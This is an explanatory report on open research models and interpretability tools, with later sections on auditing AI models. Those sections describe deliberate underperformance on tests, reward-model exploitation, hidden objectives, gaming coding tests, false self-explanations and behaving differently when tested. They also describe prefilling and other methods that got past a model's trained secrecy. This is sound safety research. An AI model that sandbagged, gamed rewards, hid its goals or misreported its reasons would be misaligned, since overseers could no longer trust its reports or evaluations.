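EleutherAI renamed the Pythia models in January 2023 so that the parameter counts in their names included both embedding tables. The 70M model had been called 19M, which left out both tables, and the 160M model had been called 125M, which roughly matches a count with one table. The 12B model had been called 13B. Anyone trying to reproduce a study from early 2023 needs to check which version it used, because the same name may now refer to different weights. The v0 files are still available under a separate label, so the original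 experiments can still be reproduced. EleutherAI has also added two models that it trained after the Pythia paper came out.

### What later projects release

Most developers of strong small models publish only the final weights, and these models are often poorly suited to studying the effect of size. The small models in Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families were trained partly on the outputs of larger models, as *Olmicro* points out, so a difference between two sizes may come from that training rather than from size. Three later projects are fully open, but they suit somewhat different kinds of research.

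| | Pythia | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Sizes | Eight, 70M to 12B | 7B and 32B | 8B and 70B | Five, 275M to 2.7B |
| Checkpoints | 154 per model | From every stage of training | Major intermediate ones, and one for each stage of post-training | 1,707 in total |
| Chat or reasoning models | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest input, in tokens | 2,048 | About 65,000 | 262,144 | About 64,000 |

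Olmo 3 has passed the most demanding test of whether a release is complete, which is retraining the model from scratch. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team did this for the 7B model, using different software and Google's own chips. They repeated both the main pretraining stage and the shorter one that follows it, and their model matched Ai2's on held-out data. They chose Olmo 3 partly because Ai2 had published its configurations and logs along with the data and code. Ai2 is listed among the authors, so the team may have had help that other researchers would not get, but the retraining is still better evidence that the release is complete than a list of published files.

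Ai2 also released several lines of post-training for Olmo 3, including one that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Researchers can use these models to study behaviour that Pythia never acquired. This kind of training takes a lot of compute. To make Olmo 3.1, Ai2 continued one reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. EleutherAI needed 136,000 GPU-hours to train all eight Pythia models once, although the hardware may not be comparable.

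Apertus comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.5 started from the final weights of version 1.0 and was trained to handle images and audio as well as text. A researcher who wants to follow the models' training from the beginning therefore needs version 1.0 too, which also has intermediate checkpoints.

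Apertus 1.5 is particularly useful for studying post-training. For the 8B model, the project published the weights before post-training and after each of its main stages: fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and training on preferences between answers. The final model went through one more stage, which trained it to follow a published charter of values. A researcher could test for a behaviour such as refusal after each stage to find out which stage introduced it. Comparing the 8B and 70B models is harder because the 70B model skipped the charter stage and trained on a different mix of preference data. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading the final models.

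### Several sizes, but different amounts of text

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models that share an architecture and training recipe, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of training. The release includes the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to decide how to adjust each weight, so that researchers can resume a run properly. It also includes logs, evaluation results and some shorter experiments comparing architectures. Ai2 also trained reasoning versions but has not released them.

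EleutherAI pretrained every Pythia model on the same amount of text, while Ai2 pretrained each Olmicro model on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. The fixed ratio keeps small models from training far longer than large ones relative to their size, and it makes performance easier to predict. A trend line Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models' scores predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points.

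The drawback is that model size and the amount of training text now change together. If the 2.7B model reproduces a fact that the 275M model doesn't, it may have a greater capacity for facts, or it may simply have been trained on that fact twelve times as often. Checkpoints only partly solve the problem. A researcher could use the 2.7B model's checkpoint at 423 billion tokens, but it would be only 8% of the way through pretraining and its weights would still be changing substantially, whereas those of the finished 275M model had already stabilized.

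After pretraining, every Olmicro model trains on another 200 billion tokens, half of them curated text and half meant to teach the model to handle long inputs. These tokens make up almost a third of the smallest model's training but less than 4% of the largest's, so the checkpoints from the end of pretraining are safer than the final models for comparing sizes.

Olmicro's architecture may also limit which existing methods researchers can use. Only one layer in five has ordinary attention. The others use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which compresses everything the model has read so far into a memory of fixed size. This saves computer memory on long inputs, but researchers can't read off which earlier words these layers drew on, the way they can with attention heads. Many techniques developed on GPT-2 and Pythia will need adapting.

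But Olmicro is much cheaper to retrain. Its technical report estimates that a machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs could train the smallest model in 1 day and the largest in 103 days. Training all five would take about 27,600 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of Pythia's total, though on much faster chips. University groups could realistically train the smallest model many times with different seeds or altered data.

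None of the newer releases repeats Pythia's combination of many sizes and identical text. Ai2's first OLMo models, from 2024, came with files recording the order of their training data, but the 1B model was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 2.5 trillion. Apertus 1.0 came closer to Pythia's design by training both of its sizes on 15 trillion tokens, but version 1.5 added 4 trillion for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. Olmo 3 has two sizes, too few to tell a steady trend from a difference between two particular models. Pythia's largest model can hardly do primary-school maths, but researchers still have good reason to use the suite when they need to vary size over a wide range while holding the text constant.

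## What internal states show that outputs do not

A doctor who uses a language model to suggest diagnoses needs to know how likely each suggestion is to be right. Michaelov and colleagues use this case to explain the information restriction problem, which is that closed models return text, but many research questions require quantities the text doesn't contain. Most ways of estimating a model's confidence start from the probabilities it computes for its possible answers. Someone with only a chat window can ask the model for a percentage, but, as with the pillow test, the figure it writes may not match the one it computes.

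### Stated confidence and computed probability

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the stated and computed figures on the same questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the probability they gave their answers, and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give one close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Because that figure hardly varies, it can't help the doctor decide which diagnosis to check.

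Computed probabilities can also be poor guides to accuracy. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If a model gave 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 were right, the gap for that group would be 0.30. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that seven models answering multiple-choice questions in African languages had an error of 0.561 for stated confidence and a still very large 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated.

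Earlier studies disagree about which measure of confidence is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. Access to token probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee a trustworthy measure, but it does let a researcher see what probability the model gave an answer, which matters more for questions like the pillow test.

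### Why asking about grammar is a different test

Linguists often test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, so the comparison is informative only if the two messages are nearly the same.

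Sampled text is a poor substitute because a model could write a thousand correct sentences without using the construction the linguist is interested in. Asking the model which of the two sentences is grammatical measures something else, as Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) found in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on about a thousand sentence pairs. For each pair, they compared the probabilities of the two sentences and asked the model to choose between them or judge each one.

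Most models did well on both tests, but often on different pairs. Agreement between the two methods, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues then compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models. The answers matched the model's own probabilities slightly better than those of an unrelated model, but not significantly better than those of a close relative, such as a version trained with a different random seed. The answers contained information about grammar but showed no sign that the model had special access to its own probabilities.

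The choice of method also affects which models look best. Song and colleagues found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked questions directly. A study limited to asking questions may therefore exaggerate the advantage of a large commercial model over a small open one.

### Reading predictions from earlier layers

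An API could in principle return all these probabilities without exposing anything else about the model. Researchers need white-box access to see what happens between the prompt and the final scores. In the pillow test, the model converts the last layer's vector at "with" into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector from an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = U h(ℓ)

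Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and U is the table of numbers that the model normally uses after its last layer. A researcher could repeat the calculation at each layer to see whether "leaves" overtakes "water" early or only near the end.

In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that earlier layers may store information in a form that U cannot convert properly. An early layer's scores may look like noise even though the vector contains the answer. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

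scores at layer ℓ = U (A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Researchers train the matrix A(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ) on many texts to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This makes early layers easier to read, but it also biases the readings towards the final answer, so the tuned lens can miss intermediate steps. Both lenses show that a layer contains information about a word, but not that later layers use it.

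A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes to a layer's vector would affect the model's later outputs, averaged over many prompts. It therefore comes closer to showing what the vector does. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Outsiders cannot reproduce that result because Claude's weights are private.

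### Linear probes

The lenses describe a vector in terms of the model's vocabulary. To look for a property that no single word expresses, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. A linear probe that answers a yes-or-no question has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the activation h = (2, 1):

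w · h + b = (2 × 2) + (−1 × 1) − 1 = 2, so p = 0.88

For the activation (0.5, 2), the sum is −2 and p is 0.12. The probe would classify the first input as having the property and the second as lacking it. Real activations often contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Researchers can choose w by training the probe on labelled examples or by subtracting the average activation for examples without the property from the average for examples with it. If the average were (0, 1.5) without the property and (2, 0.5) with it, the difference would again be (2, −1).

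In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used probes to separate grammar from probability. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so a model may reasonably assign it a higher probability than a correct sentence with a strange meaning. They damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from existing texts by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained probes on activations from OLMo, Llama and Gemma models to tell the originals from the copies.

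The probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did on three English test collections. They also worked on languages that were not in their training examples. On Swedish sentences, the probe for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probabilities were slightly more accurate than the probe on matched pairs of Dutch sentences, at 86% compared with 84%.

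The probes did worse than probabilities at recognizing implausible but grammatical sentences, which suggests that the probes had picked up grammar and not general oddness. The linguists could not have made this measurement through an API, even one that returned every token's probability.

A successful probe still shows only that information is present. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may be detecting something correlated with the property instead. A very flexible probe can also fit meaningless patterns. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. This shows how much of the success comes from the probe's own ability to fit data, but it does not rule out the other two problems.

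### Changing activations to see what the model uses

One way to test whether a model uses the information is to erase it. In the two-number example, a researcher would remove the part of h that lies along w:

(2, 1) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (0.8, 1.6)

The result has no component along w, so the probe gives it a p of 0.27, the same as any other activation treated this way. If the model then does worse at a task that depends on the property, it was probably using the erased information. If nothing changes, the model may have another copy of that information. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the directions that their deception probes relied on. They found about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion, so erasing a single direction would prove little.

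Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. A common test uses the prompt "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". The researcher first runs a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and saves the activations at one layer. They then run the original prompt, replacing that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the model now predicts "Vanessa", the patched activations contained the name in a form that later layers use. Repeating this with smaller parts of the model shows where the name is stored.

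Patching gives direct evidence that a model uses an internal state, but only for the prompts and places in the model that the researcher tries. It also requires a second prompt that differs from the first in only one way, because otherwise the researcher can't tell which difference changed the answer.

Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation while the model is running:

new h = h + αv

The vector v is often a probe's list of weights, and α sets the strength. With v = (2, −1) and α = −1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0, 2), and the probe's estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.05. If the model's behaviour changes accordingly, the direction can influence that behaviour. A successful patch is stronger evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because steering can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. Barez and colleagues add that steering may change several features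 at once, and that a direction that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its training examples represent, so researchers must decide in advance what to look for. Examining individual neurons helps little, because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Under this idea, the model gives each feature its own direction and uses only a few at a time. Sparse autoencoders try to recover those directions without labelled examples.

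An early demonstration used Pythia. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the 70M and 410M models. For an activation x, their autoencoder computes:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so c lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the active ones. The 70M model's activations have 512 numbers, so an autoencoder twice that size has 1,024 features. Training minimizes:

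‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalizes feature activity. A larger α produces fewer active features but a less accurate copy.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the features made sense by having GPT-4 describe each one from passages in which it was active. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one early layer, a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

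The features scored higher on average than both individual activation dimensions and the directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Anyone can still download the same Pythia models, but the scores also depend on GPT-4, so reproducing them exactly would require a particular version of a closed model.

A readable feature, like a probe, shows that information is present. To test whether the model used the features, Cunningham and colleagues patched them in the Alice and Bob task. On the 410M model, copying a fairly small number of features from the other prompt changed the predictions as much as copying a larger number of directions found by principal component analysis. They also removed a feature that responded to certain apostrophes, and the score fell most for "s", which usually follows an apostrophe in English.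 This is good evidence for that one feature, but they chose such examples by hand.

Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several persistent problems. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds can produce different features.

### Probes for lying

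Safety researchers hope a probe could reveal when a model writes something false despite having the information to answer correctly. Boxo and colleagues trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but their accuracy was 70% to 80% on models above 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained for reasoning.

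High scores like these can be misleading if the honest and deceptive examples differ in some other way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They gave each model fifteen roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers to questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. Although one could also call these answers acting, the researchers counted them as lies because a false answer can mislead a user even if the model is playing a part.

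In the first test, each true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a role prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role prompt. They also tried arithmetic problems in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, when the prompt asked for square brackets, the correct answer was "(13)" and the wrong one was "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for four of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

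| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

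Two of the probes that did well in the first test scored below chance in the second. All four failed when the correct answer went against an instruction, which suggests that they were partly detecting whether an answer followed instructions. The fourth probe passed both role-play tests but ranked nearly every answer the wrong way round in the arithmetic test.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on additional examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer, so that the true answer was no longer always the obedient one. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its result in the second test is more impressive because it was not trained on those roles. Other confounding factors probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for specific confounders, but only 0.171 when both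 answers followed the same role prompt.

Even an accurate probe may not be practical as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work, and a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns by mistake, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 18.9% and would still raise 10,000 false alarms per million neutral turns.

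The agents in this test ran on Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model that processed the records afterwards. The probe could therefore detect only deception that had left traces in the text. A developer could use this approach to screen a closed model's transcripts, but it doesn't replace examining the model's own activations.

### Probes for awareness of being tested

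A model that behaves well only during tests would undermine safety evaluations. Asking it whether it is being tested is awkward, because the question suggests a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead looked in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for the distinction between being tested and not being tested. They gave the model questions such as whether it knew it was undergoing an evaluation, each followed by "yes" or "no", and subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other.

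Nguyen and colleagues then used the resulting direction to separate the test prompts in an existing dataset from those typical of real use. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for a random direction. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because they chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset and tried the random direction only at that layer. The probe also classified many prompts from existing deception tests as artificial, from 37% in one set to 100% in another.

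*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applies the method to 11 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. It uses "evaluation awareness" to mean only information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, which could be as simple as layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often contained more formatting, and that the probe sometimes mistook users' maths questions for tests.

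*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this possibility on Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual comparison between benchmark questions and users' chats, then had another model rewrite some of the users' requests as benchmark-style questions. Devbunova trained a second probe on a balanced set in which tests and real requests each came in both formats. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

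| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests, as written | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognize benchmark formatting, and its false-positive rate rose to 94.5% when real requests had the same format. A second probe, trained on balanced data, had a rate of 7.2%, but its training and test prompts came from the same collections, so it may have learned other differences between the collections. The experiment doesn't directly refute Nguyen and colleagues, who built their probe from answers to questions about testing rather than from a comparison of benchmarks with chats. But it shows that a high score on the usual data is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond format.

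Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether steering along the model's internal directions could undo sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. Steering with the probes closed less than 5% of this 43-point gap, and steering with features from a sparse autoencoder closed at most 25%.

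Even the 25% recovery may have little to do with awareness of testing. The questions have four options, so random guessing would give about 25% accuracy, which amounts to recovering 22% of the lost accuracy. Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons, which has no obvious connection with tests or deception, recovered 21.8%. Some of the steering may therefore have only kept the model from reliably choosing wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues recovered much more, 83%, by adding a sentence to the prompt indicating that the model was in real use. Anyone with access to a text API could have tried this.

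## Whether auditors find more with internal access

Nguyen and colleagues compared internal tools with a prompt change on only one model and one behaviour. To compare levels of access more systematically, researchers plant a known trait in a model, which they call a model organism, and ask auditors who don't know about the trait to find it.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which developers often use in place of human judges to score a chat model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained Claude on fake articles and studies describing them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these mistakes. Claude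 began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
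| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilling | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling and searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue from there.

The table doesn't establish that auditors need the weights, because Team 4, which failed, had neither the weights nor the training data. Team 3's success suggests that the data mattered more. That team had the weights but used the model only as an API customer might. It began the model's replies with a fake private note about what to avoid mentioning, and some continuations brought up reward models and an Oxford study. The team first found the fake articles by accident, through an invented name that kept recurring in the data, but it was already planning to search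 for "reward model". No team had the weights without the data, so nobody knows whether the weights alone would have been enough. Anthropic's shorter account, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), says that data access "proved crucial" and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of four teams.

Team 1's time of 90 minutes is also less impressive than it looks, because it is the best time from a larger group. The organizers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders. They split it in two because one member, working from New York, had found the fake articles before most of the others in California were awake.

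Marks and colleagues later found that the same researcher could have succeeded without the model. They used the researcher's prompt as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. Only one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts described the invented mistakes, but one of these ranked 20th in the results.

The sparse autoencoder revealed some things that the search missed. Searching the data for a recipe to which the model has oddly added chocolate returns only more recipes. But Marks and colleagues found a feature for reward-model mistakes among the features active while the model wrote such a recipe. Another of these features was active in 96% of ordinary chats at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This is good evidence that the model's internal states can contain information that its replies do not reveal. However, the researchers already knew the secret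 when they ran these tests. They also worked out what each feature meant from the training passages that activated it, so here too the weights were useful partly because the researchers had the data.

Team 4 could in principle have succeeded, because the model listed all 52 mistakes when asked about the fictional Oxford study by name. But the team didn't know to ask about the study, and without the data it couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as someone having trained each odd habit directly.

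### Repeating the experiment on an open model

Outsiders can't rerun this audit because Claude's weights are private. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, therefore trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same fake articles and released the model and its data. In this report's terms, outsiders can now try to replicate the original findings but not reproduce them.

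Some of the findings did not replicate. Marks and colleagues used two black-box methods to get around Claude's training to keep the secret. In one, the model wrote the user's messages as well as its own, and in the other, it continued a plain-text description of the assistant's behaviour. These methods revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Claude, respectively. On the Llama version, both rates fell to almost zero after the researchers trained it to resist questioning.

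A sparse autoencoder did better, with one feature that was active when the model recommended films for no reason, added needless decimal places or exploited various other supposed mistakes. The autoencoder was available before the experiment and had been trained on ordinary Llama, so this comes closer to the case that the game left out, an audit with weights but no data. An auditor might still have missed the feature, because in ordinary Llama it responds mainly to scientific and technical text, especially chemistry. The researchers didn't run a blind game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

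Auditors with internal access have also failed in a blind test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. It reports that probes did better than black-box methods but gave false alarms, and that the auditors misclassified most of the models even when they could also fine-tune them.

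### AuditBench

Human auditors can investigate a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent, which can start every audit afresh. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, becoming more and more excitable during a conversation, or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. Each behaviour was trained into four of the models, in different ways. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

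The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then added one of three black-box tools. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the start of its reply. Success stayed at about 35% with each tool by itself. When a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time for the tools, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

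White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models, which differed in how they were trained. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. To teach the models to hide the behaviour, the researchers showed some of them replies that concealed it, to imitate, and showed others both these replies and confessions to avoid.

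| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average change with white-box tools, compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet replies | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Discreet replies and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Discreet replies | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Discreet replies and confessions | −3.8 points |

Text completion's overall score came mainly from the models trained on documents. With the helper, it succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two document groups, which implies an average of about 31% in the two conversation groups. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour may well produce another when given plain text to continue, which would explain the difference. In the hardest group, whose models had been trained on conversations and penalized for confessing, no tool of either kind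 improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Supporters of interpretability can reply that the agent used its tools badly. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed the agent features related to programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate with steering fell to 22.3%. The agent also used black-box tools badly. When it had text completion without the helper, it never used it in two-thirds of the audits.

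Some tools were also better developed than others. The helper could write new prompts to follow up the agent's suspicions, while the sparse autoencoder was always applied to the same 50 general prompts. A feature related to Russia is unlikely to be active if none of the prompts concerns foreign policy. A white-box tool that could follow up suspicions might do better. The sparse autoencoder helped in one case, raising the agent's success at spotting a bias against AI regulation from 1 audit in 16 to 8. But text completion and prefilling with the helper each revealed that bias in 15 of 16.

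Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a stronger tool that needs access to the weights. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. With these weights attached to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for their next-best tool and 44% for the best older white-box tool. AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best black-box tool, so the new tool's advantage over black-box tools may be as small as one point. The open replication of Anthropic's model revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the tool and 2 without it, but the tool never revealed the objective behind them.

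### How much access the black-box tools need

An outsider may not be able to use AuditBench's three best tools on a commercial model, because they require control over the exact text the model receives. Text completion leaves out the chat format, user sampling ends the prompt at the start of a user's turn, and prefilling supplies the first words of the assistant's turn. An API that accepts only complete chat messages supports none of them. By the definitions used here, they need a form of grey-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues compare only the agent's default chat tools, which gave it a 35.5% success rate, with what most APIs provide.

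The researchers had that control because they ran the models themselves. They also needed Llama's weights to plant the behaviours and to release the results for others to test. The strongest evidence that auditors can manage without internal access therefore comes from an open-weight model.

### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

An internal tool may appear useful only because nobody thought to ask the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. For example, a model might read ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it based only on its price and colour. Each rule used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to give the true reason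 for each decision, a third to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts, and the rest to give no reason.

An auditing program received ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
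|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's reason, obtained by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| None, but analysed by a program that knew the form of the rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would push the model towards "yes" or "no", and relevance patching is a refinement of the same idea. In all three groups, auditors did better with either method than with the ten decisions alone. But when a model gave true reasons, reading them helped more than either method. Gradient methods were therefore most useful, by roughly 3 to 5 points, when the model's explanations were false or missing. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder made little difference in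 any group.

Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly picked up which facts were in the input, whether or not they affected the decision, while gradients picked up the facts that did affect it. Relevance patching also helped the auditing program more with naming the facts a rule used than with predicting decisions. When models gave no explanation, it raised the program's score by 16.8 points for naming the facts and 4.7 points for predictions. For instance, the program could find that price mattered without finding the price at which the answer changed.

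The last row of the table gives the results for an ordinary program that looked for simple rules consistent with the ten decisions. It almost matched relevance patching when explanations were false, so some of the benefit of looking inside the model may have come from making up for GPT-5.1's poor use of the examples. In practice, though, an auditor would not know the form of the rule in advance.

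### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can improve these predictions:

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor knows from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Both accuracies are the highest achievable with the available information.

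The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the more likely answer. Its accuracy therefore depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from 50%, and a tool can't raise accuracy by more than it shifts that probability on average. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the average shift for a given amount of information.

Suppose an auditor has no idea whether a model will approve a car, so both answers have a probability of 50%. A tool then points to one answer and is right 60% of the time. The auditor's uncertainty falls from 0.693 nats to 0.673, so I is 0.020:

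√(0.020/2) = 0.10

The limit is 10 percentage points, and the auditor's accuracy does rise by 10 points, from 50% to 60%.

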